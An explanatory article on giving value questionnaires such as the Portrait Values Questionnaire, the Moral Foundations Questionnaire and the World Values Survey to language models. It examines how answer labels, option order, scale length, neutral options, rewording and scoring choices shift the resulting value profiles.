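# How prompt wording and answer format change language models' scores on value questionnaires

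## What are value questionnaires, and how is one given to a language model?

A value questionnaire is a psychological test of what a person considers important in life, such as independence, tradition, wealth or the welfare of others. The respondent rates short statements, and the researcher turns the ratings into a score for each value. Psychologists and sociologists wrote these tests for people and have used them for decades to compare individuals, age groups and countries. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and interpreting the scores as the models' values.

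A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, and the software then picks one, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to such models. The text that a user or researcher supplies is called the prompt. To test a model, researchers have to rewrite a paper form as a prompt, and they have done this in many different ways. A model can answer the same question differently when the labels or the order of the options change. How often that happens, and how large the differences are, affects how much the published scores can be trusted.

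Three instruments recur in this research: the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is based on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide a person across many situations, and he distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence here means care for the people one is close to, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature.

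The ten values form a circle in the order just given, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbours on the circle express compatible motives, and opposites express conflicting ones. For example, someone who most values control over other people will seldom value benevolence as highly. The circle also divides into four larger groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), while self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. The theory predicts which scores should rise together, and researchers can check answers from people or models against that prediction.

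Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. They split power, for instance, into power over people (power-dominance) and power through wealth (power-resources), and universalism into concern for the weak, care for nature, and tolerance. Two of the nineteen, face (one's public image) and humility, lie on the borders between the larger groups. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) therefore left both out of the four group scores in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study of 200 American adults.

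Each PVQ item briefly describes a person, for example: "It is important to him to form his views independently." The respondent rates how much this person is like them, and the researcher infers from the rating how much the respondent values self-direction. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. They list six answer options, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The ratings in between are "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "somewhat like me" (4) and "like me" (5). The questionnaire has a "he" and a "she" version, and a human respondent normally gets the one that matches their gender. Because a model has no gender to match, Rozen and colleagues used each version for half of their runs.

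The questionnaire exists in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items, which Schwartz (2021) collected in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. The longest, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the nineteen values. The PVQ-21 has two for each of the ten, except universalism, which has three. GESIS, a German institute for social-science data, documents a PVQ-21 form on which the rating scale is reversed, so that 6 means "not like me at all", and respondents may also choose "don't know". GESIS recommends inverting the ratings before scoring so that a high score means an important value.

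### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures moral concerns rather than life goals. It is based on moral foundations theory, in which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists trace moral judgements to a few basic intuitions. The 30-item version, the MFQ-30, measures five of these intuitions, with six items each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

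Those thirty items fall into two parts. In one, the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). One such consideration is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the other part, the respondent rates agreement with a statement, such as "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", also from 0 to 5. A foundation's score is the average over its items from both parts. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) followed this scoring key in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, an early application of the questionnaire to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

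Relevance and agreement are different judgements, so a faithful adaptation needs two sets of labels. Adaptations can change these labels, however. For example, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) prints the item about the defenceless animal with options from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". Using this PVQ-style scale on an MFQ statement turns a question about agreement into one about resemblance.

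In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revision, the MFQ-2. It has 36 items and six foundations, because it splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with contribution). It also drops the two-part format. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), who gave the MFQ-2 to twenty models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, quote the loyalty item "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". Respondents rate each statement from 1, "does not describe me at all", to 5, "describes me extremely well". A respondent who wants to stay neutral can choose the middle of this five-point scale, but has to lean one way on the six-point scales of the MFQ-30 and the PVQ.

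### The World Values Survey

An international network of social scientists has given the World Values Survey (WVS) to national samples in repeated waves since 1981. It covers religion, migration, politics, family and many other topics. Its questions are not based on a single theory and do not share one answer scale. The seventh wave contains 290 items, some with two possible answers, some with four and some with ten.

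Researchers who test models usually use only part of the World Values Survey. Haslett and colleagues used nineteen consecutive items that ask people to rate whether an action is justifiable, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The actions include divorce, euthanasia, abortion, terrorism and the death penalty. The items are easy to automate because they share one introduction and one scale, and models' answers can be compared with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

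Researchers also give models WVS questions through GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Esin Durmus and colleagues assembled from the WVS and other cross-national surveys (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*). Each survey question and its options become a multiple-choice prompt, and the model's reply is compared with the recorded answers of people in each country. A study based on GlobalOpinionQA may therefore be partly a WVS study, even if it doesn't mention the WVS.

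### From a printed item to a prompt

The PVQ item about independent views can serve as an example of what a researcher has to decide. The table gives one complete setup.

| Part | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are taking part in a survey about personal values." |
| Instruction | "Read the description and rate how much this person is like you." |
| Item wording | "It is important to him to form his views independently." |
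| Number and labels of options | Six: A. Not like me at all; B. Not like me; C. A little like me; D. Somewhat like me; E. Like me; F. Very much like me |
| Option order | From least to most like me |
| Rule for the answer | "Reply with one letter and nothing else." |
| Reading of the reply | Find the letter and convert it to a number, from A = 1 to F = 6 |
| Number of runs | 100, each in a new conversation |

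The first six rows determine everything the model receives. The system prompt is text that comes before the user's message and sets the role or rules for the whole conversation. Some researchers leave it empty. Haslett and colleagues put the answer rule there and, in some conditions, a nationality ("You are from China").

The instruction on the paper PVQ is to tick a box, so it has to be changed for a language model. Rozen and colleagues instead asked for a rating from 1 to 6 "without elaborating", and in that sentence they labelled only the two ends of the scale. Lee and colleagues spelled out all six options and gave them letters. They also wrote "moderately" where Rozen and colleagues have "somewhat", and addressed the item to the model, as in "It is important to you to form your views independently." Both teams say they used the PVQ-RR, and both prompts are reasonable adaptations of it,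 but the prompts differ in almost every row of the table.

The last two rows concern what happens after the model replies. If the reply is a single letter, a few lines of code can read it. But models often add an explanation, so Lee and colleagues passed each reply to a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the chosen option. Other researchers ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels as the first token of its answer. A refusal contains no rating, so researchers need a separate rule for handling it.

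Then the researcher has to combine the runs. Haslett and colleagues gave a model each item 20 times per condition and took the mean. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question 50 times and kept the majority answer. The two methods can give very different scores. If a model answers 5 in 26 runs out of 50 and 2 in the other 24, the majority answer is 5 and the mean is 3.56.

If each of the six rows that shape the prompt had just two equally sensible forms, there would be 64 possible prompts for a single item. Most studies report results from one or a few of them.

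### From answers to a profile

Once every item has a number, the researcher averages the items that belong to the same value. The resulting set of scores is the value profile. For the PVQ, the researcher usually then centres the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating over all the value items from each value score.

Centring removes differences in how highly people rate values overall. According to *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, the scoring notes for two brief questionnaires based on the same ten values, some people rate nearly everything highly and others only a few things. Schwartz's theory concerns priorities, and somebody who answers 5 throughout has the same priorities as somebody who answers 3 throughout, as Rahman and colleagues put it.

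Suppose a shortened questionnaire covers four of the nineteen values with three items each, and a model completes it twice.

| Value | Run 1: ratings | Score | Centred | Run 2: ratings | Score | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | +2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | +2 |
| Self-direction-thought | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | +1 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Tradition | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | −1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | −1 |
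| Power-dominance | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |

The average rating is 4 in the first run and 3 in the second. Every raw score is one point lower in the second run. Centring removes this uniform difference, so the centred profiles are identical.

Centring cannot always correct for such a shift. If something pushed the first run's answers up by one point instead, the three 6s for benevolence could not rise, because 6 is the top of the scale. The scores would become 6, 5.67, 4 and 3, with an average of 4.67, and the centred scores would be +1.33, +1, −0.67 and −1.67. The distance between benevolence and power-dominance would shrink from 4 points to 3 even though the priorities had not changed. Models that answer near the top of the scale are prone to this distortion.

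Centred scores also sum to zero, or nearly so when the values have unequal numbers of items, so a rise in one score forces others down. Tradition's centred score may fall, for example, only because universalism's raw score rose. The PVQ-RR scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), therefore distinguishes analyses that call for centred scores from those that do not. Centring belongs to Schwartz's questionnaires, but researchers also use it on others. Lee and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the MFQ-30. Haslett and colleagues standardised their MFQ-2 and WVS ratings by subtracting each respondent's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a respondent who favours extreme answers no longer looks different from a cautious one. Raw, centred and standardised scores are not interchangeable, so comparing two studies requires checking which kind each one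 reports.

### Who is the respondent?

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaire hundreds of times, because each new conversation starts without any trace of the previous one and each rating costs very little. A person would remember the questionnaire, get tired of it and refuse to repeat it that often. The MFQ-2 part of Haslett and colleagues' design has 36 items, 20 runs, two languages, three persona settings and 20 models, for a total of 86,400 ratings.

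The repeated answers differ because the software normally draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should return the same text.

Studies of language models differ in what they count as one respondent, a question that hardly comes up with people. Haslett and colleagues treated a model as a respondent. They averaged its runs into a single list of ratings and compared that list with the ratings of 1,032 individual people. Rozen and colleagues treated a run as a respondent. They put all 57 items into one prompt, counted the answers as one "individual", and collected 300 individuals per prompt type so they could correlate and rank the answers much as they would with 300 volunteers. Lee and colleagues treated a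 simulated person as a respondent. They wrote 200 descriptions with randomly drawn age, sex, religion, occupation, country and other attributes, and instructed each model to answer as the person described.

In a survey of people, the spread in scores reflects differences between the people. When a model answers as simulated persons, the spread reflects how it responds to their descriptions, and when one unchanged prompt is run repeatedly, it reflects only random sampling. More runs make the average more precise. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error falls from 0.1 with 100 runs to 0.01 with 10,000. But this precision applies only to one model's answers to one prompt. A different wording might move the average by half a point, and more runs with the original wording would not reveal that. Tiny error bars on a model's value profile can therefore mislead readers used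 to surveys of people.

The choice of respondent also affects the standard check on whether a scale holds together. That check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items of one scale vary together across respondents. For a scale of $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If all items move in perfect step and by the same amount, the variance of the total is $k$ times that sum, and alpha is 1. Three items with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair give a total variance of 6, and so an alpha of 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Rahman and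 colleagues, who tested the full PVQ-RR on 100 people before their main study, report alphas between 0.86 and 0.93 for the four larger value groups.

Alpha cannot be computed if a model returns the same ratings on every run, because all the variances are zero. Rozen and colleagues had a related problem with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. At temperature zero, some of its value scores did not vary, so they could not compute the correlations between values. A high alpha is also ambiguous. Across 200 simulated persons, ratings on the tradition items may rise and fall together simply because some of the persons' descriptions mention a religion and others do not. Alpha also goes up if some respondents tend to give high numbers whatever the item, even if the scale measures only that tendency. The PVQ does little to prevent this because it has no reverse-keyed items, on which agreement would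 count against the value.

### If the meaning stays the same, should the score?

Ye and colleagues present reliability and validity as the foundation of psychological testing. A test is reliable when its results stay stable across time, contexts and raters, and valid when it measures the trait it is meant to measure. A score that represents a model's priorities should at least be reliable. A model that answers "like me" when that option is labeled E should give the same answer when the option is labeled 5 or listed first. If its answer changes, the score reflects the prompt as well as the model and cannot be attributed to the model's values alone.

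Some changes that look like formatting alter the question. Swapping letters for numbers doesn't change the meaning, but replacing "him" with "you" in a Portrait Values Questionnaire item does, because the model then rates a description of itself instead of comparing itself with someone else. Putting "like me" labels on a Moral Foundations Questionnaire statement changes the question even more. People also give somewhat different answers when a survey changes its wording or the order of its options, so requiring a model's scores not to change at all would hold models to a standard that people don't meet.

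A small shift in answers matters more when value scores are close together. Rozen and colleagues use centred averages from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups as their human benchmark. The top five values lie within 0.29 points of one another, from benevolence-caring at 0.79 to universalism-concern at 0.50. On the PVQ-RR, a one-point change on one of the 57 items moves the centred score of its value by about 0.32. A prompt template that consistently changes one answer from "like me" to "very much like me" could therefore move a value from fifth place in that ranking to first.

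## Do scores change when the answer scale is rearranged or relabelled?

A researcher who turns a printed scale into a prompt must choose which end comes first, whether to label the options with numbers, letters or words, how many options to offer, whether to include a neutral one, and how to phrase each one. In most experiments, these choices affect language models' answers, though they should not affect a respondent with settled priorities. The size of the effect varies widely between models and between ways of measuring it.

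### How a change of layout reaches the answer

For every token in its vocabulary a model calculates a number, which engineers call a logit. The software then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logits depend on everything in the prompt, including the order of the options and the characters used as labels. A small change in text or layout can therefore flip the answer when two options are almost equally likely, as Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a study of language models as coders of business documents.

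Suppose a model rates a PVQ item and only two labels are likely. Label D ("somewhat like me", 4 points) has a logit of 2.0 and label E ("like me", 5 points) has 1.8, so D has a probability of 0.55 at temperature 1. The researcher then rearranges the answer list, which happens to add 0.4 to the logit of E, and the probability of D falls to 0.45. The average of many sampled answers rises from 4.45 to 4.55, while the greedy decoding answer changes from 4 to 5.

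If the logit of E had started at −1, the same change would have moved the average by about 0.02 and left the greedy answer the same. How much a score moves therefore depends on the layout, how strongly the model favoured one answer, and how the researcher scores the reply.

### Labels and positions

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, reports a large early test of labels. The paper first circulated in 2023 and was later extended to newer models. The researchers put 25 questions about facts such as sex, health insurance and income to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a yearly questionnaire of the US Census Bureau. Each prompt listed the options after the letters A, B, C and so on, and the researchers took the first-token probabilities of those letters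 as the model's answer.

They then shuffled the answer texts in every possible way (or in a large sample of ways) and kept the letters in alphabetical order. If a model responded only to the content, it would choose each letter equally often over all the shuffles. For a question with $k$ options, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore defined the bias towards "A" as

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

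With four options, an unbiased model has a bias score of 0 and a model that always answers "A" has a score of 0.75. All the models showed a substantial bias, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Some of these smaller models answered almost every question with the same letter. Training a model to follow instructions did not clearly weaken the bias. As a result of this bias, GPT-2 seems to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on which sex the prompt lists first.

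In that design, "A" always came first, so the model could have favoured either the letter or the position. To separate the two effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions independently for the older open models, so that a prompt could begin with "B. Female" and continue with "A. Male". Both biases appeared for most questions, and the letter bias was usually stronger. The position bias shrank more as models got larger.

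Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models give the label "A" a high probability because many English sentences begin with the word "a". To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which also begins many sentences, and the small models switched to preferring "I". They also tried letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S, N and L. The letter bias became somewhat rarer, but the models reacted much more to the order of the options, so a researcher who picks unusual labels may replace one bias with another.

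Most of these models are old, and several are tiny by current standards, but label preferences have not disappeared. The models tested in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), including models that reason before answering, strongly preferred "yes" or "no" on logic questions, whatever the right answer was. Numbers may have associations too, since "1" often marks first place in ordinary text and a higher number often means a better rating.

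Survey researchers usually correct for order effects by averaging over all the orders. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, most of the models' apparent preferences disappeared. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. A two-option question that splits respondents 90 to 10 has a normalised entropy of 0.47. In the census data, entropy varies widely because nearly everyone gives the same answer to some questions (most people did not give birth in the past year), while answers to others split evenly. After averaging, the models without instruction training had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to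 the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

For example, a model might answer "A" 80% of the time, whatever "A" stands for, and choose "agree" the other 20% of the time. If "agree" is option A, the model agrees in 100% of runs. If "agree" is option B, it agrees in 20%. The average is 60%, although the model chose "agree" every time it responded to the content. Averaging over orders removes the tilt towards one answer, but it also pulls the result towards the middle, and the pull is stronger the more often the label decides the answer. On a value questionnaire, a model that always took the first option would score the midpoint on every value after averaging, so its averaged scores would look the same as those of a model that really ranked all values equally.

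Census questions may be a poor test, since a language model has no sex or income to report and an even split might be the most sensible answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, without OpenAI's models, on Pew Research Center opinion polls and WVS questions. The models' answers were again closer to an even split than to the answers of any national population. This affects studies of which country a model resembles. If people in one country divide evenly over four options and 70% of people in another choose the same one, a model that answers almost at random will seem to share the first country's values.

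### Ascending or descending, number or words

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested much larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They selected 180 questions with four-point scales from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset and asked each one three times at temperature zero. They varied the direction of the scale and whether the model was asked to reply with the number alone or the exact words of the option. For the question "How important is religion in your life?", the ascending version runs from 1, "Very important", to 4, "Not at all important". The descending version keeps the numbers in place and reverses the words, so 1 means "Not at all important". The reversed PVQ-21 form that GESIS documents works the same way.

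Suppose a model replies "2" to both versions of the religion question. In the ascending version it has answered "Rather important". In the descending version the same "2" means "Not very important", which is option 3 on the ascending scale. So after the researcher converts the second reply back, the answer has moved from 2 to 3. Khan and colleagues put all ratings on a range from 0 to 1 with

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

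so a 2 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33 and a 3 becomes 0.67. The answer has shifted by 0.33. As a yardstick they used the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the same data, which is 0.114. This one answer moved almost three times as far.

Khan and colleagues report that all five models changed their answers significantly and that the average shifts frequently exceeded 0.114. They averaged the shifts over all the questions, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. An average of 0.114 would require about 62 of the 180 answers to move one step in the same direction, or fewer if some moved further.

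Khan and colleagues describe their effect size as the difference between the two averages, but their formula first multiplies each average by its share of the samples. With two equally large conditions, that halves the difference, and it would take about 123 one-step moves to reach 0.114. If they used the formula as printed, the true shifts were twice as large as reported. The 0.114 benchmark is also strict. National averages lie close together because each one averages over many people who disagree, so a single person who changed an answer by one step would also exceed 0.114. The benchmark is right for a study that claims a model answers more like Brazilians than like Japanese people, because that result depends on the differences between countries. It is of little use for judging whether models are less steady than individual people.

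Only the prompt that asks for a number also gives an example reply, "1". A model that copies this example would produce a difference between the two prompts that has nothing to do with replying in numbers or words. More generally, a model that replies with a number has to connect it with the words beside it. Replying in words avoids this step, but how common those words are in ordinary text can then influence the answer.

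A small model can react even more strongly to the direction of the scale. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered as members of different demographic groups. Flipping the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on the same 0-to-1 range, equivalent to an average of one point per item on the six-point PVQ scale. Every group's answers shifted towards whichever options came later in the list. The researchers suggest the model's small size as one reason, and they dealt with the problem by flipping the scale for half of the answers and converting those back. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also tested both directions, keeping the numbers in place and reversing the labels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a pull towards "A", whereas *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found one towards later options, so researchers cannot correct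 for order by subtracting a fixed amount and need to test each model separately.

### Four, five or six points

Khan and colleagues varied the length of the answer scale in a simulated hiring task. They took 100 cover letters for each of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and GPT-4o rewrote each letter once for each pole of the dimension. The five models then rated how likely they were to select the candidate on a four-, five- or six-point scale. The researchers also varied the role in the prompt (hiring manager, career coach or job applicant) and whether the models compared two letters directly or rated each one separately.

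The table gives the effect size for each change. For scale length and role, it is the standard deviation of the average ratings across the three versions. For the comparison of formats, it is a difference between two averages on a range from −1 to 1, so the last column can't be compared directly with the others. An asterisk marks effects with p < 0.01.

| Cultural dimension | Four, five or six points | Role in the prompt | Compared or rated separately |
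|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism / collectivism | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.043 |
| Indulgence / restraint | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.168* |
| Long- / short-term orientation | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.053 |
| Masculinity / femininity | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.076* |
| Power distance | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.102* |

The effects of scale length are small but fairly regular. If the three averages were evenly spaced, the largest value in that column, 0.088, would mean a gap of about 0.22 between the four-point and six-point averages. Changing the role had a much larger effect on three of the dimensions. Khan and colleagues regard the role as trivial, but the hiring manager in their prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could be a reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook.

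Part of the effect of scale length comes from how answers are scored. The top option of the four-point scale is "Very likely". The six-point scale adds "Extremely likely" above it, so "Very likely" becomes the fifth of six options. A model that chooses "Very likely" both times gets a normalised score of 1.0 on the short scale and 0.8 on the long one. This problem affects any comparison between studies that used different scale lengths. Rescaling to a common range does not solve it, because the formula treats the options as evenly spaced and ignores their wording. The model's answers may also change with scale length. The number 4 is the top of one scale but near the middle of the other, and ratings out of five are probably more common in training text than ratings out of six.

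Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compared scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions. They tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and asked each question ten times per format. Some questions came from a test of gender stereotypes and others from OpinionQA, a dataset of questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The two-point scale gave results very different from all the others, and the number of points mattered more than the direction. The finding on direction does not necessarily contradict the result for the other small model, Phi-3-mini. Merzlyakova and colleagues converted each answer option into a statement for the model to agree or disagree with, averaged the ratings, and measured bias and similarity to human answers. Those measures can stay the same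 while individual ratings change.

### A neutral middle or a "don't know"

A neutral option lets the model answer without taking a side, and removing it forces the model to lean one way. Whether the scale includes one matters for chat models because developers often train them to avoid taking sides. In the logit example, where mild agreement and mild disagreement are nearly tied, a neutral label would add a third likely answer.

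In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, placing lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Their prompts made the model choose one of two outcomes. Khan and colleagues tested the same eleven countries with GPT-4o at the same temperature, asking whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another. On a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", some countries scored higher than others. When the scale also had a middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all eleven countries scored exactly 0.50.

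Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the answers depend on how the question is asked and do not reveal a stable ranking inside the model. That may go too far. They asked about each pair of countries in both orders, which cancels any habit of choosing the first option. If the uneven scores in the four-point version were larger than chance would produce, something about the countries influenced the choice. "No preference" could then mean that the lean was too weak to state, or that training had made neutrality the model's expected reply to a question about whose life counts more. People also tend to choose a neutral option on such a question even when they have a slight preference. Neither scale can show which explanation is right. But the five-point result does show that GPT-4o will not state the ranking when it can decline, which the four-point scores alone would not show. Khan and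 colleagues also note that they averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between lives from fitted curves, so the rerun tests the general finding without repeating the original calculation.

The small models that Merzlyakova and colleagues tested behaved quite differently. Some questions gave too little information to answer. For instance, a story might mention a boy and a girl without indicating which of them is bad at maths. The sensible rating of "The boy is bad at math" is then the midpoint, but the models often chose one side. Across many questions, leans in opposite directions cancelled out, so the average looked neutral. The researchers acknowledge that strong disagreement could also be reasonable, because the story doesn't support the statement. GPT-4o was unanimously neutral on nationalities, but the small models were not unanimously neutral on stereotypes.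 This difference may reflect the models' size, their training or the topic, and no experiment here holds two of these constant.

A scale's midpoint matters when researchers compare the MFQ-30 with the MFQ-2, because only the MFQ-2 has one. A model that answers neutrally whenever it can will score 3 on all six MFQ-2 foundations, but its MFQ-30 scores will differ between foundations. A reader might conclude that the model showed a moral profile on the older questionnaire but not on the newer one, although its way of answering was the same.

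There is less evidence on "don't know". Many answer lists in OpinionQA include "Refused", and Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the models' answers generally matched people's answers less well when that option came first. If a value questionnaire offers "don't know", the researcher has to leave those answers out of the scoring. On the PVQ-21, one "don't know" can leave a value's score based on a single rating.

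### The wording of the options

Published prompts label the points of a scale differently. For example, the fourth point of the PVQ scale is "somewhat like me" in some prompts and "moderately like me" in others. These phrases mean nearly the same thing to a reader, but they are different tokens that vary in frequency and typical context, so the model will calculate different logits. The effect can be more direct when the model has to reply in words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2021 finding that a model's probability for one answer is split among the different ways of phrasing it, so an option can receive less probability than another only because the model would have phrased it differently.

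Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested wording and order together in a much larger study. They wrote five variants of the answer scale for each of 1,235 opinion questions from OpinionQA, arranged the options in six orders and used four label formats. The study covered eight open-weight models from four families, with and without instruction tuning.

Models without instruction tuning did not answer consistently across equivalent scales. They favoured the first options, changed their answers when the labels changed and often did not reply in a usable format. Sometimes they gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variation in responses by about half. Nearly all published value profiles come from instruction-tuned models, so the remaining half is the variation relevant to them.

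Kandlinger and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models were more consistent when randomly ordered options had no letter or number labels. They attribute this to what they call symbol-binding conflicts. A model that answers with a label has to link the label to the text beside it, and shuffling can put "strongly disagree" next to a label that more often accompanies agreement. The result may not carry over to questionnaires with a fixed order, where each label is paired with its usual answer.

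### A benchmark that hardly moved

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) report a contrary result in *AuAu*, a benchmark that tests whether language models lean towards authoritarian attitudes. It contains 15 questionnaires that psychologists have validated on people. The model reads a statement, such as a demand for more law and order and fewer civil rights, and picks a point on an agreement scale. Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models from the United States, China, Europe and Russia, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Because earlier work had found that models favour whichever option comes last, they repeated the test with the options in reverse order.

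Across models, the shares of authoritarian answers under the two option orders correlated at 0.93. Reversing the order raised the share by 3 percentage points on average, with an interval from −6 to 13. The paper concludes that option order does not significantly affect its experiments. However, a 13-point change would be a substantial part of the gap between the models with the lowest shares, near 20%, and those with the highest, above 50%. The average change is still much smaller than one would expect from the other studies.

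Several differences between *AuAu* and the experiment by Khan and colleagues could explain the gap. The models in *AuAu* are newer, although Khan and colleagues tested some of the strongest of their time and *AuAu* includes small and untuned models. Einwiller and colleagues used each model's recommended sampling settings and repeated each statement ten times, so when two options are nearly tied, rearranging the scale changes the average only slightly. Khan and colleagues used temperature zero, at which the same near-tie can switch the answer entirely from one option to the other. The statements in *AuAu* may also produce firmer answers, because a chat model's training gives it more reason to reject harsh treatment of minorities than to call religion "rather" or "not very" important.

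The choice of score probably matters as much. Einwiller and colleagues counted only whether an answer was on the authoritarian side, so their score misses a move from "agree" to "strongly agree", whereas Khan and colleagues counted every step. Many of the 15 questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts as less authoritarian. Suppose the new order pushes every answer one step towards agreement on a questionnaire with five ordinary and five reverse-keyed items. The changes cancel out, so the total stays the same even though all ten answers have changed. A correlation across models compares totals, so it cannot detect this either.

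So the models' individual answers may have changed even though the average scores in *AuAu* were stable. Counting the statements on which each model changed its answer would show how often this happened.

The distinction matters for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has no reverse-keyed items. The same push would raise all 57 ratings, except those already at the top of the scale. Centring would remove the increase if every rating rose equally, but a change of layout mostly affects answers the model was undecided about. Those ratings would rise past the firmest ones, changing the order of the values in the profile.

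## Do scores change when the question is reworded or translated?

Researchers vary the questions as well as the answer options. They paraphrase items to see whether a model responds to the meaning or to particular words, replace pronouns, and translate whole questionnaires. These changes can alter the answers, as a new layout can. But a new version may ask something slightly different, in which case a different answer is reasonable.

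### When does a paraphrase keep the meaning?

One PVQ-40 item begins "It is very important to him that his country be safe" and adds, in a second sentence, that the state must watch for threats. A paraphrase without "very" describes a milder person, whom more respondents would call "like me". Dropping the second sentence removes a claim about the state that some respondents will dislike. Adding "not" makes the item a different, reverse-keyed question.

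Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on 180 topics, with paraphrases and translations, for about 8,000 questions in total. Two of the researchers read every English paraphrase and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics and none of the 396 on uncontroversial ones. In one rejected pair, the first question asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. For Chinese, German and Japanese, 546 annotators judged whether a set of paraphrases all asked the same thing. They said yes more often than chance would predict, which is only weak evidence that the paraphrases were equivalent.

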